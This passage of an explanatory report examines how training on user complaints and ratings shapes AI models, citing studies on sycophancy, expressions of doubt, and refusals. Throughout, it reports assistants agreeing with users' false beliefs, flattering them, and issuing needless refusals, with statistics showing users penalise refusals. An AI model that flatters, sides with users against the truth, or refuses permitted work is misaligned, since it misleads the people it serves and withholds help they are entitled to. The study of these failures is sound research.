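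A gentler method can have the same result if it is repeated. *Learning from negative feedback, or positive feedback or both* (Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) derives a target in which each reply's new probability is proportional to its old probability times (1 − the probability of a negative label). One round barely changes the flu assistant, which still corrects the user 79% of the time. If the developer repeats the process, each time starting from the latest model, and users keep complaining at the same rates, then after 100 rounds the assistant corrects the user 4% of the time, agrees 46% of the time and deflects 50% of the time. Small updates on complaints are therefore safe only if somebody checks their cumulative effect.

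### Whether real reward models favour agreement

The example assumes that agreement draws fewer complaints than correction. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when a reward of any kind increases agreement with false beliefs, and then checked how often real reward models meet the condition. Their theorem is exact for the KL-regularised optimum:

change in the probability of agreeing = Cov(agreement, exp(r/β)) / Z

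The covariance is over the old policy's replies to a prompt, and agreement is 1 if a reply endorses the user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't. The paper's β is the inverse of the one used here. Under weak pressure, agreement rises if agreeing replies have a higher average reward than the rest. In the flu example, those averages are −0.01 and −0.054, so agreement rises.

The change also depends on how varied the assistant's replies were before training. If it had started with 99.9% corrections, 0.1% agreements and no deflections, the same training would have lowered corrections to 87%.

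Shapira and colleagues tested publicly available reward models on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each question, they generated and scored 64 replies that went along with the user and 64 that gave the correct answer. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. They then had a model write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing among more replies made the result more sycophantic on the questions where agreeing replies had the higher average score, and more truthful on the others.

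So training on human preferences doesn't always push a model towards agreement, and on most of these questions it pushed the other way. But these were general-purpose reward models, not ones trained on complaints. Shapira and colleagues share Schulman's suspicion that the bias is stronger when people judge replies to their own prompts, but they didn't test it.

They propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of agreeing replies, just large enough to return agreement to its old level, and they prove that this changes the trained policy as little as possible. The method needs a reliable detector of agreement, which they admit is hard to build because users often imply their beliefs without stating them. In the flu example, a penalty of about 0.0275 brings agreement back to 5%, but corrections recover only to 8% and deflections rise to 87%. Adding a penalty on sycophancy alone to a complaint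 target therefore mostly makes the model more evasive.

### KTO and its two weights

KTO, short for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, needs no reward model. For each reply labelled good or bad it computes s = log(new probability / old probability), which is positive if training has made the reply more likely. It compares s with a reference point z, an estimate of how far the policy has moved overall. The value of the reply is then

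- λ_D × σ(β(s − z)) if the label is good
- λ_U × σ(β(z − s)) if the label is bad

where σ is the S-shaped function from the InstructGPT reward model. The loss is the reply's weight (λ_D or λ_U) minus this value, averaged over the data. Minimising it makes good replies more likely and bad ones less likely. Because σ flattens out at both ends, a reply that has already moved a long way gets very little further push. The name comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and feel losses more strongly.

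The two weights let a developer decide how much a thumbs-down counts relative to a thumbs-up. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend setting them so that the total weight of the good examples is 1 to 1.5 times that of the bad ones. The Claude ratings from October 2024 had about three thumbs-ups for each thumbs-down. At that ratio, each thumbs-down would count two to three times as much as a thumbs-up.

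The researchers suspect that giving good examples more weight helps because most benchmarks reward producing good answers more than avoiding bad ones. They suggest giving bad examples more weight for tasks like preventing toxic output. In one experiment, halving the weight on good examples cut the model's score on a set of hard reasoning tasks from 52.6 to 30.5, while doubling the original weight lowered it to 45.3.

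KTO can work with very few good examples if their weight, λ_D, is high enough. Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded 90% of the good replies in a training set, raised λ_D to 13.33, and still got a better model than with direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular method that trains on pairs of replies. This is encouraging for companies with unbalanced feedback. But the labels came from a research dataset of preferences and GPT-4 judged the results, so the experiment can't show what happens when the labels are biased towards flattery.

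KTO's handling of disagreement could also be a problem here. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that if people disagree about two replies to a prompt, the ideal KTO policy with equal weights always gives the reply that the majority prefers. They present this as an advantage, since DPO can favour the minority's choice. But if 60% of users preferred to hear that antibiotics work on flu, the policy would tell the other 40% the same thing. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) uses KTO in its experiments with simulated users because companies mostly get thumbs ratings, not paired comparisons.

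### Where the lost probability goes

A thumbs-down marks one reply as bad without showing what the assistant should have written. Because the probabilities of all possible replies add up to 100%, lowering the probability of the penalised reply raises the combined probability of all other replies.

A language model gives each option a score and turns the scores into probabilities with softmax, which makes each probability proportional to exp(score). A training step against a reply of probability p lowers its score by η(1 − p), where η is the step size. It also raises the score of every other reply by η times that reply's own probability, so the most probable of them rise the most. The table shows the effect of one very large step, η = 1, with each of the three flu replies treated as a single option.

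| | Correct | Agree | Deflect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 80% | 5% | 15% |
| After a penalty on a correction | 74% | 6% | 20% |
| After a penalty on an agreement | 90% | 1% | 9% |

When training penalizes the most common reply, both alternatives become more likely, and deflection gains more because it was already the more likely of the two. When training penalizes an agreement, deflections lose 6 points, which is more than agreements lose, even though nobody complained about the deflections.

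In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) describe a squeezing effect. They prove that, in a simple softmax model, the penalised option always loses probability and the most likely of the other options always gains. The rest tend to lose too, and they lose more when the penalised option was unlikely to begin with. *SPS* (2026) extends the argument from single words to whole replies.

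Ren and Sutherland also looked for the effect in real language models, the largest with 2.8 billion parameters. They used DPO, which trains a model to make the preferred reply in each pair more likely and the rejected one less likely, on replies written by other models or people. As training went on, both replies became less likely, as did rephrasings of each. The probability shifted to the words the models already favoured most. The log-probability of those words rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data, faster than that of preferred replies rises when a model trains on them directly. Ren and Sutherland think this may be why models sometimes start repeating the same phrases after such training.

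To fix this, they first trained the models to imitate both the preferred and the rejected replies, so that the rejected ones were no longer improbable when the penalties began. After four passes of DPO, ChatGPT preferred the resulting model's replies to the ordinary version's 69% of the time, and Claude did so 60% of the time. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) also attributes the problem to penalties on replies that are already very unlikely, and proposes weakening only those penalties.

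Training on thumbs-downs may be less prone to squeezing, because users rate replies that the deployed assistant gave, and most of those had a high probability under the model. The risk would grow if a company trained a new model on complaints about an old one. Even without squeezing, the probability taken from a disliked reply goes to replies that were already likely, whether or not they are true.

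### Wrong answers and unwelcome ones

That tendency is useful in mathematics. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on 7,500 competition problems. A program compared each final answer with the right one. In one version of the training, they penalised wrong solutions and gave no reward for right ones.

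| Training | Solved on one attempt | Solved at least once in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% |
| Penalties for wrong answers only | 75.7% | 96.9% |
| Rewards for right answers only | 74.1% | 91.2% |
| Both (the PPO algorithm) | 76.6% | 96.3% |

Penalties alone did almost as well as the full method on a single attempt, and they preserved the model's variety of approaches, which rewards alone reduced. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the way a penalty on a wrong step moves probability to the alternatives in proportion to how likely they already were. A model that is strong in mathematics already has good alternatives. The updates also stop once the model no longer makes the mistake.

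Performance declined noticeably when training on negative labels alone continued for hundreds of steps. Adding rewards for right answers, at a tenth of the usual weight, prevented this. The experiments used only Qwen models, which are unusually good at mathematics, so a weaker model might have fewer good answers to shift toward when its wrong ones are penalized.

Cheng (2026), in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, draws a much broader conclusion from results like this. He argues that developers should focus on what people reject instead of what they prefer. In his view, preferences depend on context and can't be fully specified, so a model trained on them learns surface features such as agreeing with the user. He says errors are separate, can be checked, and stay errors in every context. Each new prohibition rules out more bad replies, until nearly everything left is acceptable.

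Cheng offers no new experiments, and his argument depends on negative labels marking real errors, which complaints often don't. Whether the antibiotics reply gets a thumbs-down depends on who asked and what they hoped to hear, and Cheng objects to preferences because they depend on context in the same way. A long list of prohibitions also permits the reply "I can't discuss medication", since it contains no false statement. Cheng concedes that helpfulness may be hard to define by what to avoid.

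The training in mathematics worked because the checker penalised every wrong answer and no right ones. It counted a solution without an answer as wrong, so the model gained nothing by evading the question. But users complain about some correct replies and don't complain about most agreements and deflections. If a checker gave the flu assistant −1 for every agreement or deflection and 0 for every correction, corrections would rise from 80% to 92% of replies even at β = 1, a hundred times the value in the complaint example. Once the assistant always corrected the user, the checker would give no more penalties, whereas users would still complain about 6% of the corrections.

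## Who complains, how rarely, and after which replies

In the flu example, users gave a thumbs-down to between 1% and 6% of replies. Published logs from real assistants have far lower rates. In *UXBench*, Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2026) counted 65 dislike clicks in 40,000 sessions with a popular Chinese assistant, or about one per 600 sessions. The team, mostly from Tencent, also used software to search the same sessions for other signs of displeasure.

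| What the user did | How the software recognised it | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the request | Wording close to the previous message | 10,337 |
| Rephrased the request | Wording close to the previous message | 4,773 |
| Skimmed the reply | Next message came too soon for the user to have read it | 756 |
| Complained in words | Set phrases | 199 |
| Dismissed the reply | Set phrases | 187 |
| Clicked dislike | The button | 65 |

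The log contains about 160 repeated requests for every dislike. Some people may have asked again just to get a second version, but a company that counted only dislikes would miss most of the displeasure in this log.

Professionals at work don't click feedback buttons much more often. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) followed 372 developers who used Google's in-house coding assistant over nine weeks. The developers gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. Meta's 0.1% rate for heart reactions is in the same range.

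At rates this low, training would hardly change the flu assistant unless the developer weakened the KL penalty by lowering β or sampled the rated replies more often.

Low rates also make it hard to compare two versions of a model. Suppose a company tests each version in 40,000 sessions and the first gets 65 dislikes. The second would have to get about 44 or fewer for the difference to be unlikely to be chance. A real improvement of 20% would usually go undetected, and twenty users who readily click dislike could decide the result. The largest companies can collect more sessions, but that doesn't help if the people who click are unrepresentative.

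Most ratings are positive. *Who's in Charge?* sampled 563,612 Claude ratings from October 2024 to November 2025, and 79.8% were thumbs-ups. The monthly share rose from 72.8% in December 2024 to 83.7% in October 2025. Specialists may be harder to please. In *How Helpful is LLM Assistance in Network Operations?* (2026), people building a large demonstration network gave a chatbot 265 positive and 124 negative ratings (68% positive). One negative rating came after someone asked the chatbot to check whether an address was reachable, which it could not do. These percentages don't measure the share of replies users liked, because nearly all replies in ordinary use are unrated.

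### Who gives feedback

A selection effect is a distortion that arises because the people who give feedback differ from those who don't, or because they give it only after certain replies. The Google ratings could easily be distorted in this way. The 200 or so ratings came from about 120 conversations, so at most about 120 of the 372 developers rated anything. At least two-thirds of the developers gave no ratings in nine weeks, although all 372 used the assistant regularly.

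Some people don't know they can complain. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback by Design*, interviewed 16 people about what they do when a chatbot goes wrong. The five inexperienced users were generally unaware that they could give feedback, and one said that ChatGPT "never asked me to". This group included retired people, schoolteachers and high-school graduates, so the interviews can't separate the effects of age and experience. Language skills probably matter too, at least for typed complaints. Even experienced users said they found it hard to explain why a reply was wrong.

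People give feedback much more often when they are asked for it. *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (2026) describes a trial in which 11 people tested an assistant and feedback was collected on each completed analysis. They sent 96 pieces of feedback for 111 conversations, though the rate varied by participant, from two pieces for every three conversations to one for every conversation.

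Whether a user dislikes a reply also seems to depend on who the user is. Hong and colleagues gave language models a conversation and asked them to predict whether the user had reacted well or badly. The models' accuracy rose by 4.5 percentage points on average when they were told to work out first what sort of person the user was. Telling them to reason step by step, or giving them examples, didn't consistently help.

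None of this measures how much more readily one group complains than another. To measure that, a company would have to know how many bad replies each group received, including unreported ones.

### Fewer problems or fewer reports

Cities have the same difficulty with their complaint lines. A neighbourhood that reports few dangerous trees may have few dangerous trees, or its residents may not bother to call. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, separated the two possibilities by using duplicate reports. The first report about a tree establishes that there is a problem. After that, the speed at which other people report the same tree reveals how readily people in the area complain. In the simplest version of the method, the reporting rate is

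λ = number of further reports / total time the city watched for them

The period measured for each tree starts at the first report and ends when the city inspects or works on the tree, or after a fixed time, whichever comes first. If reports arrive at random at a steady rate λ, the average time before a problem is first reported is 1/λ.

In an invented example, two neighbourhoods each report 20 fallen trees and the city takes five days to inspect each one, so each neighbourhood has 100 tree-days in which further reports can arrive. Residents of the first send 50 further reports, so λ, the rate of reports per fallen tree, is 0.5 a day and the first report takes two days on average. Residents of the second send 25, so λ is 0.25 a day and the first report takes four days. If somebody clears every unreported tree after five days anyway, the first neighbourhood fails to report e^(−0.5 × 5), or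 8%, of its fallen trees, and the second fails to report 29%. The 20 reported trees therefore imply about 22 fallen trees in the first neighbourhood and 28 in the second.

Liu and colleagues applied the method to 223,416 requests about street trees in New York. They estimated that a hazardous tree in poor condition waits 2.2 days for its first report in Manhattan and 4.3 days in Queens. Some neighbourhoods reported problems three times as quickly as others. Areas with higher incomes, more college graduates and more white residents tended to report faster. Reporting speed also varied widely between neighbourhoods in Chicago, though some of the demographic patterns were different. The researchers checked their estimates using storms, because they knew roughly when the storm damage had happened.

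Simple counts would have been misleading. Neighbourhoods with more reported incidents per tree were, if anything, slightly slower to report each one.

The method works only if several people independently come across the same problem, so it doesn't easily extend to private problems such as bed bugs or food poisoning. Most chatbot replies have a single reader, so for most conversations a company would have no duplicate reports to count. It could try the method on faults that many users run into, such as the same wrong answer to a common question.

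### How training can favour the louder group

Unequal complaint rates can change how an assistant treats everyone. Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 replies to experienced programmers and 1,000 to beginners, and can't tell the two groups apart. Each group gets 100 bad replies, which are too long for the experienced users and skip steps for the beginners. Experienced users complain about 9% of their bad replies and beginners complain about 3% of theirs, a threefold gap like the one between New York neighbourhoods. Training then makes all replies shorter, because nine complaints are about length and only three are about skipped steps.

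| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Bad replies to experienced users | 100 | 40 |
| Bad replies to beginners | 100 | 220 |
| All bad replies | 200 | 260 |
| Complaints from experienced users | 9 | 3.6 |
| Complaints from beginners | 3 | 6.6 |
| All complaints | 12 | 10.2 |

Complaints fall by 15% while bad replies rise by 30%. At these rates, fixing one bad reply for an experienced user reduces total complaints even if it causes two new bad replies for beginners. The company could correct for this if it knew the 9% and 3% rates, but its logs contain only the complaints.

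### When people speak up

*Who's in Charge?* suggests that people are more likely to rate a reply that was notably helpful or notably bad, though the study didn't measure this. The New York data support the idea that people are more likely to report worse problems, at least for trees. People reported hazards at about 3.3 times the rate at which they reported illegal tree damage, and within each category they were quicker to report the trees that inspectors later judged riskier.

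Thumbs-ups on Claude outnumber thumbs-downs by about four to one, but the feedback users type is more often negative than positive. Nam and colleagues used a language model to classify the tone of developers' follow-up messages, and it labeled about 7% of all turns negative and 1% positive. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) found positive feedback in only 1.25% of user messages and explains that satisfied users often just end the conversation. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) also found that praise is rare in chat logs, while complaints are frequent in later messages.

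These are different products with different users, but the reversal has a plausible explanation. Typing "that's wrong, try again" may get the user a better answer, whereas clicking thumbs-down does almost nothing to help with the task. A satisfied user has nothing more to request, but may click thumbs-up as thanks. If so, a company that trains on typed complaints will hear mostly from people in the middle of a task and learn little about replies that users accepted and acted on.

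The mix of feedback can also change as a model improves. *Who's in Charge?* found that, among rated Claude conversations, the share about software fell over the year while the share about personal and emotional matters rose, possibly because Claude made fewer basic mistakes and so fewer people complained about them. Ratings about personal matters would then make up more of the data even if users gave no more of them than before, and a model trained on the new data would learn more from those ratings.

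### What users can notice

Users can complain only about faults they notice. In Manhattan, it takes an estimated 111 days for someone to report a root, sewer or sidewalk problem, compared with 2.2 days for a hazardous tree. This is partly because root problems are usually less dangerous, but the city's inspectors also pointed out that these problems are often underground, where residents can't see them.

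Many errors in chatbot replies are similarly hard to see. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues found in *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025) that practical guidance, information-seeking and writing account for nearly 80% of ChatGPT conversations, and that more than 70% of use is unrelated to work. People who ask for guidance or information often can't check the answer, and outside work there may be no colleague or test to catch a mistake later.

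Some users could check replies but don't. Sharma and colleagues interviewed experienced users, one of whom called his checking "more of a gut check". Another admitted to copying and pasting replies when short of time.

The best evidence that people rate assistants less accurately when they can't check the answers comes from *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), an experiment in which participants answered questions with advice from either a helpful or an unhelpful assistant. Those who were told the right answers along the way rated the helpful assistant as more likeable and more reliable. Those who weren't told rated the two about the same on both. They still had some sense of the truth, since an assistant arguing for a true answer persuaded them far more often than one arguing for a false answer, and they rated the two assistants differently on deceptiveness.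 But a thumbs-up probably measures something close to likeability, and they did not rate the unhelpful assistant clearly lower on that.

Users readily notice length and tone. Verbosity was the most common fault among the badly received replies that Hong and colleagues collected. These replies averaged 836 characters, against 748 for the well-received ones. The researchers describe the negative cases as mainly about verbosity, weak engagement and emotional insensitivity, not factual errors. The assistant may have made few factual errors, so this doesn't prove that users overlooked them. Still, much of what a reward model learned from about 17,000 likes and dislikes was probably about style. The model predicted users' reactions correctly 77% of the time, better than any of the 26 general-purpose models the team tried.

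### Leaving instead of complaining

Dissatisfied customers can also leave without complaining. The economist Albert Hirschman called this "exit", in contrast to "voice", which means complaining in the hope that things will improve. Exit is easy with a chatbot, because a user can close the window or switch to a competitor.

The experienced users Sharma and colleagues interviewed said they restarted the conversation, tried another company's model, or accepted a poor answer and fixed it themselves. One said he would abandon a task within 15 to 20 minutes if it wasn't working. People who do complain may not complain again. In a sample of 2,000 complaints, Hong and colleagues found that over 83% of the conversations ended immediately after the assistant responded poorly to the complaint.

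It is harder to show that bad replies make people give up an assistant. Nam and colleagues compared the tone of developers' messages over four weeks with whether they used the assistant at all in the next four. Those who stopped had been more negative, but the correlation was only 0.15, so tone accounts for about 2% of the variation in whether developers stopped. Developers stop using a tool for many other reasons, including a change of project.

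The complaint rate falls when dissatisfied users leave. In the example with the two groups of programmers, complaints fell from 12 to 10.2 per 2,000 replies when the assistant began to give shorter answers. If half the beginners then stopped using the assistant and everyone else behaved as before, the company would log 6.9 complaints per 1,500 replies. The complaint rate would have dropped from 0.60% to 0.46%, partly because the company had lost people whom the change had hurt.

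The users who dislike sycophancy most may be the first to stop using an assistant. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, studied 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025 in a large Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Some users had tested the assistant by deliberately proposing bad business ideas, and it praised the ideas. Others asked the same question with a different slant, pretended to be somebody else, or compared the answers with those of a rival chatbot.

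Many users who spotted the flattery wrote custom instructions telling the assistant to challenge them, a topic that came up in about 8% of the discussion. Some learned to skip the compliments, others moved to another chatbot, and a few stopped talking to AI about personal matters. Users can do all of these things without complaining to the company. Even a custom instruction that works perfectly makes the feedback less informative, because a user who is good at spotting flattery no longer sees the default replies that other users get.

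Some users valued the validation, including people dealing with trauma or isolation, and the researchers also observed complaints when ChatGPT seemed cold. Using word lists, they estimated that 9.96% of the discussion was positive about sycophancy or related behaviour and 9.46% was negative, but the method is too imprecise for that difference to mean much. If critics of the flattery leave or write custom instructions while those who like it stay and complain about coldness, training on complaints will make the assistant warmer and more flattering. The study doesn't show how often this happens, since it covers only people who chose to post on Reddit and didn't track who left.

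### Ratings of conversations that may harm the user

*Who's in Charge?* comes closest to measuring how users rate replies that may be bad for them. The study looked in Claude conversations for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a user would come away with false beliefs, hand over moral judgements to the assistant, or let it make personal decisions that didn't fit the user's own values. Claude most often risked distorting a user's picture of reality by agreeing with what the user already believed.

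The researchers first classified 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. A small Claude model removed irrelevant ones, such as purely technical work, and a larger one graded the rest from none to severe on each risk. Its grades were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time. That is a lenient test on a four-level scale, especially since the later analysis depends on telling mild from moderate. Severe cases of the most common type, distorted beliefs, made up 0.076% of conversations. Moderate or severe cases of any type made up about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but under 1% of those on software.

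The researchers then ran the same classifier on the 563,612 rated conversations. For all three types, conversations with a moderate or severe risk had a higher share of thumbs-ups than average. The pattern also held within each subject area, so it isn't just that people who discuss their relationships rate more generously.

They also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened. The share of thumbs-ups was still above average when a user seemed to have adopted a false belief, but well below average when a user had acted on Claude's advice against his own values or had taken on a moral judgement that wasn't his. This is probably because people who have come to believe something false usually don't know it. The classifier often recognised harmful actions and judgements by the user's expressions of regret, such as "I should have listened to my own intuition", and people who say that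 are unlikely to click thumbs-up.

The study could only examine each conversation separately, so someone who sent a message that Claude had written, regretted it and never mentioned it again would look like a satisfied user. Each rating also applied to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful reply. Users may have liked these conversations for their warmth or detail rather than for the risky part.

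Finally, the researchers tested whether this preference carries over into training. They wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering replies and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times. One of Anthropic's reward models, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, then picked the best answers. The share of disempowering replies barely changed when the reward model picked from a larger number of answers. So it didn't favour such replies, as the raters apparently did, but it didn't select against them either.

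## What human raters mark down: correction, doubt and refusal

The Claude logs can't show how users would have rated a more careful reply. Researchers can get closer to an answer by comparing how people rate different replies to the same message. Several have done this with corrections, admissions of doubt and refusals, which users may not welcome.

### Correcting a mistaken belief

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, started with choices that people had already made. They took 15,000 pairs of replies from the data Anthropic had collected to make its assistants more helpful. A crowdworker had picked the better reply in each pair. GPT-4 then compared the two replies on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's own beliefs. The researchers estimated what each feature was worth with this formula:

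P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Each φ is 1 if reply A has more of the feature, −1 if reply B does, and 0 if they don't differ. Each α is that feature's weight, and σ is the same S-shaped function as in InstructGPT's reward model. An α of 0.24 raises A's chances from 50% to 56%, which is about the largest effect any single feature had.

Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Truthfulness also helped, so raters could still prefer a correction if its other strengths outweighed the disagreement. The formula predicted 71.3% of choices it hadn't been fitted to, about the same as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

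Sharma and colleagues then directly compared truthful replies with agreeing ones. They collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. Each prompt had three possible replies: a bare correction, a correction that explained why the user was wrong, and a reply that agreed with the user. To make the agreeing replies as persuasive as possible, they generated 4,096 versions of each and kept the one that a reward model scored highest.

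The reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2 scored the agreeing reply higher than the bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction included an explanation, it usually beat the agreeing reply, although the agreeing reply still won 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. The 95% figure probably reflects a penalty for curt answers as well as for corrections, since the bare corrections gave no details and the agreeing replies were the best of thousands. The assistant should therefore probably explain to the flu patient why antibiotics won't help, instead of just telling him that they won't.

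Crowdworkers without internet access also compared the explained corrections with the agreeing replies, with five people judging each pair. They tended to choose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The experiment tested whether people can tell a true argument from a persuasive false one. The mistakes were somebody else's, so it didn't test whether people mind being corrected.

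The reward model's errors matter more when training optimizes heavily for its scores. Sharma and colleagues told a model to agree with users, generated 4,096 replies to each misconception, and used the Claude 2 reward model to select the best one. For the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the selected replies were sycophantic. With a perfect judge, which always preferred a truthful reply if there was one, the figure was about 25%. So for roughly half of these misconceptions, a truthful reply was available but the reward model scored a sycophantic one higher.

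Assistants of that time gave in easily when users challenged their answers. Claude 1.3, for example, wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. Ratings couldn't explain all of this, because Claude 2 was already sycophantic before its reinforcement learning began, though some kinds of sycophancy increased during that training. Shapira and colleagues also found mixed results when they tested public reward models in 2026.

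### Taking the user's side

Many people ask an assistant about a quarrel, where there is no fact to look up. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven AI models, including GPT-5, on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that all 2,000 posters were, but the models disagreed in 51% of cases on average.

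The researchers then tested how people rate such replies. In one experiment, 804 people each read one reply to one of four of these posts, imagining they had written the post themselves. Half the replies were GPT-4o's own, which took the poster's side. The others were rewrites in the same style that followed the forum's verdict. In another experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o over eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the person's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite.

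Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) added an experiment to the version of the study published in *Science*. They told some of the 801 participants that the reply came from an AI and the others that it came from a human. The table gives the effect of siding with the user, in points on a seven-point scale.

| | Imagined conflict | Imagined conflict, AI or human source | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
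| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of coming back for advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

People gave higher ratings to the replies that made them less willing to repair the relationship. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a supportive one. Participants didn't seem to notice the bias, since they called the supportive model "objective" and "fair" about as often as the critical one.

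A half-point difference on a seven-point scale doesn't convert to a number of thumbs-downs. If people click only when they are very annoyed, the difference in complaints could be much larger or much smaller than the difference in average ratings.

The critical replies were also unusually critical. In the live chats, the researchers told the model to disapprove of whatever the person had done, and they had asked for ambiguous conflicts. Some participants had probably done nothing wrong and were right to rate that advice poorly. The imagined conflicts don't have this problem, but they weren't the participants' own. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral replies for comparison, partly because people often read a neutral reply as support. An assistant might therefore avoid much of the penalty by not objecting.

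### Admitting doubt

An assistant can also lose marks for saying it isn't sure. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) searched four datasets of human and synthetic preferences for expressions of doubt, such as "I'm not sure, maybe", and of certainty, such as "I'm 100% certain". The OpenAssistant project had used the datasets to train an open-source reward model.

Raters mildly disliked expressions of doubt but did not particularly favor confidence. Doubt appeared in 4.47% of the texts they chose and 5.02% of those they rejected. If there were equal numbers of chosen and rejected texts, a text that expressed doubt won about 47% of the time. Texts that emphasized certainty won 48% of the time. In direct comparisons, doubtful texts won 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than confident ones.

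The reward model penalized doubt much more strongly than the raters did. Zhou and colleagues used it to score the opening words of replies to questions about capital cities. Plain openings like "It's" averaged 4.03, confident ones 0.82 and doubtful ones −1.86. By the InstructGPT formula, the 5.89-point gap between plain and doubtful openings would mean a 99.7% chance that a rater prefers the plain one. These fragments contained no answer, so there was almost nothing to score except the wording, which would presumably count for less in complete replies. Even so, the scores illustrate how a faint tendency in the ratings can become a strong one in the reward model.

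Raters may have had a good reason to prefer the texts that expressed no doubt, since some of the doubtful ones they rejected may have been wrong. Zhou and colleagues also gave multiple-choice questions to nine models from 2023. Answers expressed with doubt were right 32% of the time, compared with 53% for answers expressed with certainty. Training on task success wouldn't necessarily encourage models to express doubt either, because a test that marks answers only as right or wrong gives no credit for it.

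Expressing doubt helps the reader, though. In a quiz about obscure capitals, participants could rely on an AI's answer or look it up, gaining a point for relying on a right answer and losing one for relying on a wrong answer. In a separate test without points, people relied on plain statements about 90% of the time, as often as on confident ones, so leaving out the doubt had the same effect as claiming to be sure.

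| Marvin's wording | Good decisions while the wording was misleading | Good decisions afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Sounded sure of five wrong answers | 76% | 86% |
| Sounded unsure of five right answers | 66% | 98% |

When Marvin's wording always matched its accuracy, participants made good decisions 97% of the time. Wording that was too doubtful hurt their decisions more at first than wording that was too confident, but they recovered completely once the wording became accurate. After overconfident wording, they didn't recover within the 50 rounds. Each group had only 25 people, so the exact figures are uncertain. Still, if raters mark down doubt, training on their ratings moves a model toward overconfidence, which did more lasting harm in this study.

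Zhou and colleagues found signs that this had happened. The versions of GPT-3 and Llama 2 without RLHF expressed doubt more often than certainty, and the versions with RLHF did the reverse. Those models are long out of date, and newer assistants may handle doubt differently.

### Refusing

People dislike refusals far more than doubt. The best-known evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users type a prompt, see replies from two models and vote for the better one. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed 49,938 of these votes, using a classifier to sort the replies. The classifier matched his hand labels 88% of the time.

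| Type of reply | Won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| Ethical warning followed by an answer | 38% | 34% | 28% |
| Warning about the model's limits followed by an answer | 30% | 39% | 31% |
| Refusal because of the model's limits | 16% | 46% | 39% |
| Refusal on ethical grounds | 8% | 51% | 41% |

Ethical refusals beat an ordinary answer only 4% of the time, and technical refusals 13%. But an ethical warning didn't lower the win rate if the model then answered the question, so users seem to have been marking down the missing answer and not the moralising. A warning about the model's limits lowered the win rate by a few points even when the model also gave an answer, which fits Zhou and colleagues' finding about doubt.

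The reason ethical refusals did worse than technical ones is less clear. Pasch suggests that ethical refusals make users feel judged. Some were probably also mistakes, since models had refused prompts about topics like dark humour and cheating in video games. Users were more forgiving when the prompt was clearly sensitive, for example if it involved something illegal, and when the refusal was detailed and addressed what they had asked.

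*Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) varied the style of refusal and had 480 participants rate 3,840 replies to potentially harmful requests. Flat refusals got the worst reactions. The best alternative was partial compliance, in which the model gives general information but leaves out details that someone could act on. This cut negative reactions by more than half. Whether the user had an innocent reason for asking made almost no difference to the ratings. A model trained on such ratings would learn to give partial answers to everyone, which may be good for some requests and bad for others.

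Votes and ratings come from people who have agreed to give them, whereas Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, looked at what users did next in ordinary chat logs. An assistant's replies are partly random, so it sometimes refuses one request and answers a nearly identical one. Kireyev compared how often users sent another message after refusals and after answers. This is close to a natural experiment, as long as no unmeasured feature of the prompts affects both whether the assistant refuses and what the user does next.

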